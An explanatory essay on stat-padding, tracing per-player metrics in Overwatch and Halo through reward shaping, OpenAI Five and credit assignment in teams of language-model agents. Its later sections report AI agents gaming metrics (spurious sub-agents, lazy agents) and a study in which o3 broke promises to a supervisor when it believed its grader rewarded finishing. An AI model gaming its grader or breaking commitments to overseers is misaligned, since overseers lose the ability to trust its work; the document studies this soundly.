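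In December 2017, Mercer announced in *Upcoming Competitve play changes for season 8* that Blizzard would remove the adjustment for players in the Diamond tier and above. He wrote that every point matters at that level and that players shouldn't be thinking about how to optimize their personal performance but "should just be trying to WIN." He also defended the adjustment, saying it rewarded effort, penalized inactive players and more quickly gave fair matches to people new to the game or to a hero (a playable character). Players in the lower tiers kept it.

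Mercer gave no figures on padding, so his post is good evidence of what worried Blizzard but not of how players behaved. The change would make a good test, because it affected Diamond players but not the Platinum players just below them. If Diamond players had been padding, their kills and damage should have fallen relative to Platinum players' after January 2, 2018, and they should have spent more time on the objective. Blizzard also narrowed the range of skill allowed within a team that season, which complicates the comparison, though that change mattered most at the top and bottom of the scale.

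That same December, Blizzard introduced a similar adjustment in Heroes of the Storm, another of its team games. Blizzard Watch's *Blizzard fixing excessive negative rating adjustments in Heroes* (2018) reports that strong players received negative adjustments so consistently that many of them suspected a bug. An individual metric can thus give players inaccurate ratings even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

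Overwatch 2 dropped the adjustment for everyone. Blizzard's *Overwatch 2 Developer Blog* explains that kills and damage help a team only if they help it move the cart or capture a point. It adds that for some heroes, especially those who support their teammates, it is hard to tell whether the numbers reflect skill. Basketball has the same problem with players whose help doesn't appear in the box score.

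Blizzard argues that wins and losses are enough, because over many matches with random teammates and opponents, the player is the only constant. That is right for someone who joins matches alone. But if two friends always play together, their results can't show which of them is better, just as plus-minus can't separate two basketball players who are always on the court together. Blizzard also says that matches are less predictable at lower ratings, so each result there reveals less about the players. That may be one reason individual statistics seemed worth keeping longer in the lower tiers.

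### A leaderboard that rewards playing more

Since February 2024, Overwatch has updated players' ranks after every match and shown them what affected the change, such as beating a team the system had favored, according to Blizzard's *Revitalizing the Overwatch 2 Experience*. *Overwatch Ranking System, Explained*, ProSettings' guide to the 2026 version, lists adjustments for winning and losing streaks and for a teammate who leaves, but none for individual statistics.

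The game's leaderboard has a different weakness. It ranks players by a Challenger Score, which goes up with wins and down with losses. In an example from Blizzard's *Weekly Recall*, a win is worth 50 points and a loss costs about 16. At those values, a player needs to win only about a quarter of his matches to break even:

16 / (50 + 16) ≈ 0.24.

Someone who wins half his matches gains 17 points a match on average, so he can climb by playing more. The score therefore partly measures free time, though this isn't stat-padding, since he may be trying his best to win every match. In PCGamesN's *Overwatch 2's director promises to "restore confidence" in its new ranking system*, the director says that the next season's leaderboard will give more weight to rank, although extremely committed players will sometimes still outscore others who have played less.

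### What Microsoft gained by counting kills

Microsoft's rating system TrueSkill, developed for the Halo shooters, by contrast originally used only the teams' final standings. ROTEL's *The Matchmaking Process* quotes two of TrueSkill's creators, Graepel and Herbrich (2006), as saying that a rating system should force people who want high ratings to play in the spirit of the game.

A team's result is weak evidence of any one member's skill. Microsoft estimates that its TrueSkill rating system needs about 46 games to identify a player's skill when two teams of four play each other, and 91 when the teams have eight players each.

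*TrueSkill 2* (2018) describes a version of TrueSkill that also uses each player's kills, experience, tendency to quit, skill in other game modes and membership in a squad. It predicted the winners of past Halo 5 matches 68 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the original, which was barely better than guessing between two teams.

The comparison probably overstates the new version's advantage, though. A matchmaking system is designed to create teams of equal strength. If it uses the old ratings, most matches will be between teams that those ratings put about even, and any information the ratings leave out will look especially useful. The 16-point gain also comes from all the additions together, so it doesn't show how much counting kills helped.

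Kill rates do seem to have helped predict wins. A summary of the paper by a Halo player, gamer_152, in *TrueSkill*, reports that win rates differed by up to 13 percentage points between players with high and low kill rates, while the original system predicted a difference of only two. After some of Halo 5's modes began using the new version in April 2018, the game's lead matchmaking designer reported that the weakest tenth of players went from winning 37 percent of their matches to winning 50 percent. The new ratings evidently still worked when kills first began to count, but if players later learned to chase kills at their team's expense, a high kill rate would become a less reliable sign of skill.

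Documentation for a team shooter, ET: Legacy, warns of stat-padding and recommends rating players by match results alone. Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, set a more formal requirement that a player seeking the highest possible rating should never benefit from playing worse. They prove that their own system meets it, though for contests that rank individual players rather than teams. They write that the TrueSkill 2 paper discusses such properties but doesn't rigorously justify them.

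### How Halo limits the damage

Halo Infinite, a later game in the series, gives each player two ratings. *Closer Look*, by the game's developer, 343 Industries, explains that a hidden rating determines a player's opponents and can rise after a loss if the player performed well. Personal performance also affects the player's visible rank, but that rank never rises after a loss or falls after a win, and it moves by at most 15 points a match.

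This rule keeps a player's visible rank from rising after a defeat in which he got a lot of kills. But 343 Industries says that the visible rank moves toward the hidden rating in the long run. If someone raises his hidden rating by padding his kills, his visible rank will rise more after later wins and fall less after losses, so the rule delays the reward for padding but doesn't remove it.

The studio later abandoned the performance adjustment for its highest-ranked players. In *Ranked Update*, Tashi writes that players above 1800 points began to gain seven points for every win and lose seven for every loss, and that the studio then lowered the threshold to 1700. The stated reasons are that players liked the change and played more, with no mention of padding. The result is still roughly the arrangement Overwatch adopted in 2018, in which individual statistics affect most players' ratings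 but only match results count for the best players. That seems a reasonable compromise, because the best players have the most to gain from learning what the formula rewards, while newcomers benefit most if the system can judge them after a few games.

Some players want a lower rating because it gets them easier opponents. Activision, the publisher of Call of Duty, describes how a player can lower his ratio of kills to deaths by repeatedly killing his own character. Counting only deaths caused by enemies prevents this. A rating based only on wins and losses can also be manipulated, since a player can lose on purpose. Ebtekar and Liu point to Pokémon Go, where players exploited a rating system that could reward deliberate losses. That system makes larger adjustments for players with erratic results, so a player could lose for a while and then gain more from each win.

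### The robot that stayed by the ball

A person may ignore his rating, but reward shapes how an AI player trained by reinforcement learning behaves. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in the future. If there is an easier way to earn reward than playing well, the program will tend to learn it.

The best-known early example is a soccer-playing robot described in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Two other researchers reportedly rewarded the robot for touching the ball, because possession is important in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as it could, which raised its individual metric without helping its team. The paper gives this account secondhand and without data.

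Ng and colleagues also proved that a certain kind of extra reward can't cause this problem. The designer gives every situation *s* a value Φ(*s*), which measures how promising it is, and rewards the *change* in that value when the robot moves from *s* to *s*′:

extra reward = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is a number slightly below 1, and a reward one step later counts only γ times as much as one now. Let Φ be 1 when the robot is touching the ball and 0 when it isn't. The robot then gets a reward of γ for touching the ball and −1 for letting go on the next step, which counts as −γ. The two cancel, so the robot gains nothing by vibrating beside the ball. A rebound count has no such deduction, so a player can keep adding rebounds that his teammates would have collected anyway.

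The theorem guarantees that the extra reward won't change which behavior is best under the original reward. It doesn't ensure that the original reward is a good one or determine how a team should divide its reward. If each robot's original reward is for the goals it scores, the robot will still have a reason to shoot when it should pass.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained a team of AI players for Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. Matches last about 45 minutes, so a reward only for winning would come far too late to show which of thousands of actions had helped. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner and colleagues (2019) therefore also rewarded each hero during the match, for example for collecting gold and experience. Killing an enemy already brought a hero so much of both that they subtracted 0.6 from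 its reward for each kill to avoid making kills too attractive.

They then blended each hero's reward with the team's average. If hero *i* earned ρᵢ by itself and the average for the five heroes was ρ̄, it received

*r*ᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄.

The team spirit setting, τ, ranges from 0, where each hero keeps its own reward, to 1, where all five receive the same amount.

For example, suppose hero E dies while holding off the enemy, and this lets its teammates win a fight. These invented rewards average 2.

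| Hero | Own reward | Received at τ = 0.2 | Received at τ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6.8 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| C | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| E | −5 | −3.6 | 0.6 |

If E had stayed away and everyone had received nothing, the team would have been worse off by 10. But at the lower setting, E loses 3.6 by helping, so training would discourage it from helping again. At the higher setting, it gains 0.6. E gains from helping only when τ is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

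Team spirit also reduces what a player gains by taking rewards from a teammate. If E picks up gold worth 1 that A would otherwise have collected, the team's total stays the same and E gains 1 − τ, which is 0.8 at the lower setting, 0.2 at the higher one and nothing when τ is 1. Even a fully shared reward reflects only what it counts. Gold may be much more useful to A than to E, but the shared reward for it is the same whichever of them collects it.

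### Learning quickly and learning the right thing

Berner and colleagues wanted the heroes to act for the whole team, which calls for a τ of 1. But they found that a lower setting made the training signal less noisy early on, so the heroes could more easily learn basic skills such as fighting. In its 2018 account of an earlier version, OpenAI reports that it raised τ from 0 to 1 during training.

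A simple calculation shows why a shared reward slows learning. Suppose a hero discovers an action that adds 1 to its own reward and doesn't affect its teammates. Each hero's reward also varies by luck, independently and with variance *v*. The number of trials it takes to detect an effect grows with the variance divided by the square of the effect. With individual rewards, that is *v* / 1² = *v*. With a fully shared reward, the effect is only 1/5 and the variance is *v*/5, so the figure is

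(*v*/5) / (1/5)² = 5*v*.

A hero needs five times as many trials to learn the same thing from the shared reward. With ten heroes it would need ten times as many, the same proportion as in Microsoft's estimate of how many games a team rating needs. But when an action mainly helps teammates, as E's did, a hero given more trials with individual rewards only learns more reliably not to do it.

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. The win shows that this training method can produce excellent team play, but it doesn't show how much team spirit contributed, because OpenAI also used an enormous amount of computing power and many other techniques. The early reduction in noise is more direct evidence for starting with a low τ, though it concerns how fast the team learns, not how good it eventually becomes.

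Other researchers have tried to reduce the noise without giving each player a separate goal. Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, trained units in the strategy game StarCraft to fight together. Their method keeps the teammates' actions fixed and gives each unit credit for

(estimated team result with its action) − (average estimate over the actions it might have taken).

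This is close to the counterfactual contribution in the padding condition. A unit gets no credit for a success that would have happened whatever it did, and it can get credit for helping a teammate. But the program also has to learn the estimates, and while they are inaccurate, it may reward the wrong unit.

*Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2019) describes a population of AI players trained on a capture-the-flag game. Each player had its own rewards for events such as picking up the flag or tagging an opponent, and team results determined which rewards were kept. The training replaced the settings of players that won less often with copies of more successful players' settings, with small random changes. A reward for a useless event would therefore tend to disappear if it made its player lose matches. This method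 needs a great many matches, and a reward for an event that neither helps nor hurts the team could survive for a long time.

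## Per-agent metrics in teams of language-model agents

Dota keeps an exact count of each hero's gold, but a team of language-model agents mostly produces text, so anyone who wants to score each agent must first decide what to count. For example, three agents might be asked to fix a bug in a program. The planner reads the bug report and writes a plan, the coder changes the program, and the tester runs it and reports what still fails. The team succeeds if the finished program passes tests that none of the agents has seen.

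An agent could raise any of the common per-agent metrics without making success more likely.

| Metric | What it counts | How to raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Messages the agent sends | Split one report into five |
| Tool calls | Searches, file edits, test runs | Run the same test again |
| Milestones | Intermediate goals that a judge links to the agent | Join in just before a teammate reaches one |
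| Judged contribution | A score from another model that reads the log | Write confident summaries of teammates' work |

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of how researchers train such teams, lists padded messages and needless tool calls among five failures that recur in the literature. One remedy is to reward a tool call only if the whole task succeeds. That helps less in a team that usually succeeds, because most of its needless calls would still earn the reward.

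### How MultiAgentBench credits milestones

*MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of agents on six kinds of task: writing a research proposal, building in Minecraft, diagnosing database errors, coding, bargaining, and playing the deception game Werewolf. Each task was divided into milestones. While the agents worked, a language model followed the log and recorded when the team reached a milestone and which agents had contributed. An agent's score is the fraction of the task's milestones that were credited to it, and the team's milestone score is the average of its agents' scores.

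Suppose the bug fix has four milestones, and the judge credits the planner with one, the coder with two and the tester with one. Their scores are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25, and the average is 0.33. If the judge had credited all three agents with every milestone, each agent and the team would have scored 1, even though the final program would have been the same.

An agent could probably collect milestones without helping. The formula doesn't compare the run with what would have happened without the agent, so credit depends on how the judge decides who contributed. A tester that posts "agreed, and remember to handle empty input" just before the coder finishes might get a share. The milestones are also loosely defined. In the research task, a team can reach one by answering five key questions about its proposal or by improving an earlier set of answers, so a light rewording might count. Zhu and colleagues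 compared their metrics with human judgments, but a person who reads the log sees the same misleading message. They used existing models and did not train them to collect milestones, so their agents had no particular reason to pad.

The average also understates the performance of large teams. In the research task, the average fell as the team grew from one agent to seven, which Zhu and colleagues attributed to the greater complexity of working together. But if the judge credits each milestone to a single agent, a team of seven that reaches every milestone scores 1/7, or about 0.14, while one agent that does the same scores 1.

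The benchmark has a separate score for the finished work, and another for coordination, in which a model judges how well the agents communicated and planned. In Minecraft, the model with the highest coordination score, 75.0, had the lowest task score, 0.21. The best builder scored 33.6 on the task and only 61.5 on coordination. In coding, the ranking of the five models by coordination was the exact reverse of their ranking by task score. With five models and six kinds of task, one such reversal could be luck. Zhu and colleagues still call coordination a good indicator of task performance, because the same model came first on both in three kinds of task. Their results show this for only two, bargaining and Werewolf, in which the agents have conflicting goals. (All five models are now old, but the formulas would work the same way with newer ones.)

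### Leaving one agent out

A more direct way to measure an agent's contribution is to rerun the same tasks without it, which isn't possible with the games used to calculate adjusted plus-minus. Suppose these are the results for the bug-fixing team.

| Agents at work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Planner, coder and tester | 0.80 |
| Planner and coder | 0.78 |
| Coder and tester | 0.50 |
| Planner and tester | 0.10 |
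| Coder alone | 0.45 |
| Planner alone, tester alone or nobody | 0 |

An agent's leave-one-out value is the full team's success rate minus the success rate without that agent. This value is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for the planner, 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70 for the coder and 0.80 − 0.78 = 0.02 for the tester.

These values add up to 1.02, although the team's success rate is only 0.80. Many of its successes need both the planner and the coder, and leave-one-out credits each of them with the whole success. This double counting is a problem when dividing a fixed reward among the agents, but not when deciding whether to drop one of them.

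The Shapley value, which Biancalani and colleagues used to rate basketball players, avoids this double counting. It considers every order in which the three agents could join the team and averages what each agent adds to the success rate when it joins.

| Order of joining | Planner adds | Coder adds | Tester adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, coder, tester | 0 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Planner, tester, coder | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
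| Coder, planner, tester | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Coder, tester, planner | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Tester, planner, coder | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Tester, coder, planner | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Average | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

Each row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too. For a set *N* of *n* agents, with *v*(*S*) as the success rate of the agents in *S*, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

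where the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include agent *i*. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the agents in *S* join before *i*.

Both methods rank the tester last, but a count of messages could easily rank it first. The tester posts a report after every test, so it might send 14 messages while the planner sends 2 and the coder 8. It would then account for 58 percent of the team's messages while adding two percentage points to the team's success rate.

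For the tester's difference of 0.02 to be twice its standard error, the evaluator would need about 3,300 runs with the tester and as many without it, or somewhat fewer if both sets used the same tasks. The planner's difference of 0.30 would need fewer than 20 of each. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares four multi-agent systems with a single agent under the same limits on text processed, and runs each system once on each of 48 tasks with each of two models. This is a useful test of whether a team is worth using. But if a system passes 80 percent of 48 tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is about six points, which is too large to detect a tester that adds two points.

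The number of possible groups is also a problem. Three agents can form 8, counting the empty one, and ten can form 1,024. Leave-one-out needs only one extra set of runs for each agent.

### Why the difference reward is aligned

The difference reward applies the same idea to a single act. Wolpert and Tumer proposed it for training groups of programs. Let *G*(*a*) be the team result when an agent does *a*, and let *d* be a default act, such as sending no message. The agent receives

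*D*(*a*) = *G*(*a*) − *G*(*d*).

If the agent switches from *a* to another act *b*, its reward changes by

*D*(*b*) − *D*(*a*) = [*G*(*b*) − *G*(*d*)] − [*G*(*a*) − *G*(*d*)] = *G*(*b*) − *G*(*a*).

The default cancels out, so Δm equals ΔG in the notation of the padding condition, and the agent can't raise its reward without raising the team result by the same amount. This holds for any default, as long as the agent's behavior can't change *G*(*d*).

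That condition can fail in a team that works together for a long time. Suppose the planner starts to keep important facts about the program in private notes, and the coder comes to rely on its plans. The full team still succeeds 80 percent of the time, but without the planner, the coder and tester now succeed 40 percent of the time instead of 50. The planner's leave-one-out value has risen from 0.30 to 0.40 only because it has become harder to replace. An evaluator can prevent this by measuring the default with a copy of the coder that has never worked with the planner.

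A Shapley value doesn't have the same guarantee, because it also depends on how an agent would do in smaller teams that never work on the task. Suppose the tester starts writing its own complete program, as good as the coder's, which the team uses only when the coder is absent. The tester now succeeds 45 percent of the time alone and 78 percent with the planner, but the full team's success rate stays the same.

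| Agent | Leave-one-out before | Leave-one-out after | Shapley before | Shapley after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Coder | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.295 |
| Tester | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.295 |

The tester's Shapley value has risen about ninefold while the team's success rate stayed at 0.80. If this metric is the tester's reward, the extra program is padding, like rebounds a guard takes that the center would have collected anyway. The tester's reward would still be much higher than before even if its program confused the other agents and lowered the team's success rate to 0.79.

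*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes training teams of language-model agents with Shapley values. It argues that an agent that duplicates a teammate's work would get almost no credit. That is true of leave-one-out scoring, but the Shapley value splits the credit equally between two agents that can do the same job. The paper includes no experiments.

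Leave-one-out also undervalues agents that duplicate each other. After the change, the coder and the tester each look nearly worthless, because either can replace the other. An evaluator who dropped both would be left with a planner that never succeeds. Dropping one agent and then measuring the rest again avoids this mistake.

### What deletion does to the other agents

The effect of leaving out the planner depends on the method. If the coder is told to follow the plan below but finds only a blank space, it may do worse than it would in a team designed without a planner. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) formalize this objection in *The Trace Is the State*. When later agents read an agent's message word for word, replacing the message with a blank gives them input they would hardly ever see in normal work. More runs don't reduce the resulting error in the agent's credit, because every run contains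 the same blank.

The same error applies to every message the agent might have sent at that point, so it doesn't change which message ranks highest. As the cancellation above shows, an agent in training would still learn to choose the best one. But the error can distort comparisons between agents, because a blank may confuse the coder a great deal when it replaces the plan and hardly at all when it replaces a test report. For someone deciding whether to drop the planner, the best comparison is between the full team and a coder and tester whose instructions don't mention a plan.

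Chen and colleagues suggest replaying the run from a saved point instead. Their method, C3, restores everything the agents had written before a given message and has the agent that wrote the message write several alternatives to it. The rest of the team then finishes the task several times from each alternative. An alternative's credit is its average result minus the average result of the others.

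Suppose the planner writes four alternative plans and the team carries out each one four times. The first plan succeeds 4 times, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1. The first plan's credit is 4/4 − (3 + 2 + 1)/12 = 0.50. The others get 0.17, −0.17 and −0.50.

Chen and colleagues also work out how noisy such credits are. With *n* alternatives, *c* runs from each and a variance of σ² in the results that follow any one alternative, the variance of a credit is

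σ²*n* / (*c*(*n* − 1)).

For pass-or-fail results, σ² is at most 0.25. With four alternatives and four runs each, the standard deviation is then about 0.29, so the gap between the second and third plans in the example could easily be due to chance. The formula has no term for the number of agents.

### How well replay worked

Chen and colleagues tested C3 mostly on a two-agent team that solves math problems. One agent writes a plan and the other writes the solution. With four runs from each alternative, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 fresh runs. Rankings from two separate sets of 16 runs had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. The correlation was 0.29 for a critic, a model trained to predict each alternative's value without running it.

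They also checked whether the method gives consistent rankings. For the first message in each of six kinds of team, they split the runs in half and compared the rankings from the two halves.

| Team | Messages per task | Real differences between alternatives (variance) | Noise (variance) | Agreement between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 2 | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| Three in a chain | 3 | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
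| Two agents, two turns each | 4 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
| Planner, two parallel solvers, integrator | 4 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.28 |
| Five in a chain | 5 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
| Ten in a chain | 10 | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

In the ten-agent chain, the two halves barely agreed. The noise was only about twice that of the two-agent team, but the real differences had almost vanished. The first agent in that chain only restates the problem, and one restatement is about as good as another. So the low agreement doesn't show that replay would fail for a more important message later in the chain.

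Replay also helped in training. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the two-agent team scored 82.8 percent after training with C3, 74.5 percent when both agents shared one score for the whole run, and 69.3 percent with a critic. Each message was limited to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the team scored 88.5 percent before any training and 89.5 percent after training with C3. Much of the gain under the shorter limit may therefore have come from learning to fit a solution into 512 tokens. But C3 used 37 percent fewer tokens than the critic method under the 2,048-token limit, because it reuses the start of each run. Two plans with four solutions each take 10 messages, while eight complete runs take 16.

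An evaluator can't use C3's credits to tell which agent contributes most. C3 compares each alternative message only with others from the same agent, so the credits average out to about zero for both a brilliant coder and a useless tester. They show which of an agent's messages are better than usual. To decide whether the team needs the agent, the evaluator still has to compare it with something else, such as a cheaper model in the same role or no agent at all.

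### When a log isn't enough

Replay is exact only if loading the saved point restores everything that affects what happens next. According to Chen and colleagues, the record must include what each tool received and returned, any lasting memory, and the decisions about which agent acts next. If a coder has already sent an email or changed a live database, restoring the text of the conversation won't undo that action.

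*From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), proves that a text log may not show even whether an act helped or hurt. Suppose a build system's cache is out of date half the time, and the log doesn't record when. The coder clears the cache exactly when it is out of date, and every task succeeds. If an old cache would have ruined the build and clearing a good one is harmless, clearing helps on average. If an old cache is harmless and clearing a good one would have ruined the build, clearing hurts on average. The log is the same in both cases, so collecting more of it wouldn't help. Restoring the same state and running the task with and without clearing the cache would settle the question.

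Reruns take many model calls, though, and Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) object in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that each one also changes the text that later agents read. They use a single run instead. A language model traces each important part of the final answer back to the messages it came from, and the method computes a kind of Shapley value from those links. In a three-agent medical team, its rankings of the agents correlated at 0.81 with those from ordinary Shapley values. It needed 85.7 percent fewer model calls because it ran one team instead of all seven that three agents can form.

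This method resists some padding. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, agent B supplies a key piece of evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the final answer from B's original. C gets no credit because the answer doesn't depend on its version, whereas a count of messages would credit all three equally. But if E had read C's version, C would get a third of the credit for rewording something E could have used as it was. Tracing where text came from shows how the team produced an answer in one run, but not what it would have done if an agent had acted differently. Jiang and colleagues found cases in which an agent had supplied little of the answer's content, but the score dropped sharply when they disturbed its work.

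### Kimi K2.5's needless sub-agents

The clearest report of something like stat-padding in a team of language-model agents comes from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Its model Kimi K2.5 can act as an orchestrator, which splits a task into parts and starts sub-agents to work on them at the same time. It can direct up to 100 sub-agents, according to the announcement of the model.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains that an orchestrator in training may settle into doing everything with a single agent and never learn to share out the work. Moonshot therefore added a reward for starting sub-agents. This created a new problem, which the report calls "spurious parallelism": the orchestrator could greatly increase its measured parallelism by starting many sub-agents without dividing the task in any meaningful way. To prevent this, Moonshot also rewarded the share of subtasks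 that the sub-agents completed. The full reward was

*r* = λ₁ × (reward for starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result).

During training, Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero. Suppose, for example, that a correct result is worth 1 and starting ten sub-agents adds 0.1. The orchestrator then gains from starting ten useless sub-agents unless they lower the chance of a correct result by more than ten percentage points. Once the extra reward has shrunk to 0.01, a drop of more than one point outweighs it, and at zero the orchestrator gains nothing from useless sub-agents. The reward for finished subtasks can't remove this incentive alone, because an orchestrator could hand out trivial subtasks that are certain to be finished.

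Moonshot also changed how it measured time. It counted the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent at each stage. If one agent needs 60 steps for a search, three sub-agents taking 20 steps each reduce the total to 21, including one step by the orchestrator. An uneven split of 50, 5 and 5 steps gives 51. Adding seven sub-agents that take three pointless steps each to the even split leaves the total at 21, even though somebody has to pay for the extra computing.

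In broad searches, the finished system was up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and its accuracy score rose from 72.8 to 79.0 percent. But as Zhang's survey of training methods notes, Moonshot hasn't published enough detail for others to reproduce the training, so it is hard to tell how common the needless sub-agents were or which of the countermeasures stopped them.

Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents fixed, partly because a right or wrong final answer isn't enough to tell which sub-agents did their jobs. This avoids having to divide credit among the sub-agents, but it also means that they don't learn from the work.

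### Lazy agents

When all agents share one reward, no agent can pad it at the team's expense, but one may still stop contributing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied a two-agent system called ReMA, in which one agent plans and the other carries out the reasoning. Training rewarded both agents for a correct final answer, a shared reward like OpenAI Five's with team spirit set to 1. The reasoning agent often ended up sending blank messages or repeating what the planner had written.

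Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's influence by blocking the model from attending to one message and checking how much its predictions for the next message changed. Both agents had substantial influence before training. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew.

The effect on results was mixed. The MATH500 score fell from 75.0 percent before training to 74.4 percent after it, a difference of three problems. The average over seven sets of problems rose from 50.2 to 52.0 percent. But a single agent trained in the ordinary way averaged 55.1 percent, and the team should at least have been able to match that.

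Unlike people who slack off on a team, these agents had no effort to save. Zhang and colleagues attribute the slacking to the training formula, which divides the weight of each turn by the number of turns in the run. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in a successful two-turn run but only 1/4 in a successful four-turn run. Training therefore favors moves that end the conversation sooner, such as sending a blank message. This explanation seems incomplete, because the same division should also penalize each move more in a short failed run than in a long one. Zhang and colleagues say that short failures are penalized less, which doesn't follow from the formula.

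The experiments support removing the division. They tested a version of the system that drops the division, adds a reward for influence, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again. This version scored 78.6 percent on MATH500 and averaged 58.4 percent over the seven sets. With the division put back, its score on a set of olympiad problems fell from 52.3 to 47.9 percent. Without the reward for influence, it fell to 45.3 percent.

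The reward for influence is a per-agent metric, and an agent could pad it. It measures how much a message affects the next one, whether or not the effect is good, so a confident but mistaken plan could score well by completely changing a coder's work. In these experiments the agents also received a reward for a correct answer, which limits the incentive to pad, and their results improved. Ranking agents by influence alone would lack that safeguard.

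## Testing whether AI agents pad their metrics

A reward for influence can produce padding because training changes an agent so that it earns more of the reward. Athletes have a similar incentive because their statistics can affect their next contract and their place in the record books, but a fixed language model has no career that its statistics could affect. If an evaluator runs the model once and counts its messages afterward, the count can't have influenced what the model did.

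A per-agent metric can cause padding only if it affects how the agent behaves. It may be part of the reward in training, or the agent's instructions may mention it. Someone may use it to choose which agents to keep, or developers may adjust the system until it improves. These cases need different tests. For example, removing a metric from the instructions won't remove a habit the agent learned in training.

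### Pressure from training

Few methods for training teams of language models give every agent the shared reward unchanged, according to *Avalon-M1* (2026). Some train only the planner, as Moonshot did, and others estimate what each agent contributed. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds an individual reward for each agent to the team's reward. In one version, an agent earns its individual reward by producing output in a valid format. A useless act can earn this reward, but a useful one earns just as much, so the agent has little reason to prefer the useless act.

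A badly divided reward can do much more harm. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes two simulated chefs, one of whom had to supply the other with ingredients. When the chefs shared the credit for intermediate steps, they scored about 66. When only the chef who performed a step got the credit, they scored 0.4. The supplier wasn't padding anything, but training gave it no reason to help. (The chefs were not language models. A language model only designed their rewards.)

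Padding can also spread when nobody rewards it. Suppose half of a tester's runs contain needlessly long reports. The team succeeds in 60 percent of those runs and 50 percent of the others, because the long reports happen to come with more careful tests. If training copies only the successful runs, the share with long reports rises from 50 to about 55 percent. In a simple case like this, the Price equation from evolutionary biology gives the increase:

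change in the trait's share = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward = 0.025 / 0.55 ≈ 0.045.

If no run contained a long report, the covariance would be zero and training would have no long reports to reinforce. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses this equation to track traits in small language models. In its simulations, traits positively correlated with reward became more common, and negatively correlated traits became rarer.

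Teun van der Weij and colleagues offer a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favors strategies that work in many environments, such as working out what earns reward and doing that. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. A model that can work out the scoring rule has an advantage everywhere, including in environments where a trick for padding one particular metric is useless.

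### What o3 did when it believed the grader had changed

Direct evidence shows that training can make a model favor whatever its grader, the automated process that scores its output, seems to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader behaves like one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

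Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Each copy then got a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The results below are for two versions of OpenAI's o3, taken from different points in a training run without safety training.

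| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 runs, so chance can't explain the growth in the gap. This is one task and one model, but the model's choices between neutral coding styles also shifted toward those the grader favored over the same training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, points out that a model can also exploit its grader out of a narrow habit, such as always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about reward.

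Neither Højmark's experiments nor van der Weij's framework shows how reward-seeking agents behave in a team. Such an agent will send needless messages if its grader counts messages. But reward-seeking could even help the team if the grader counts only the team's successes, because the agent should then help its teammates.

### A private share of the credit

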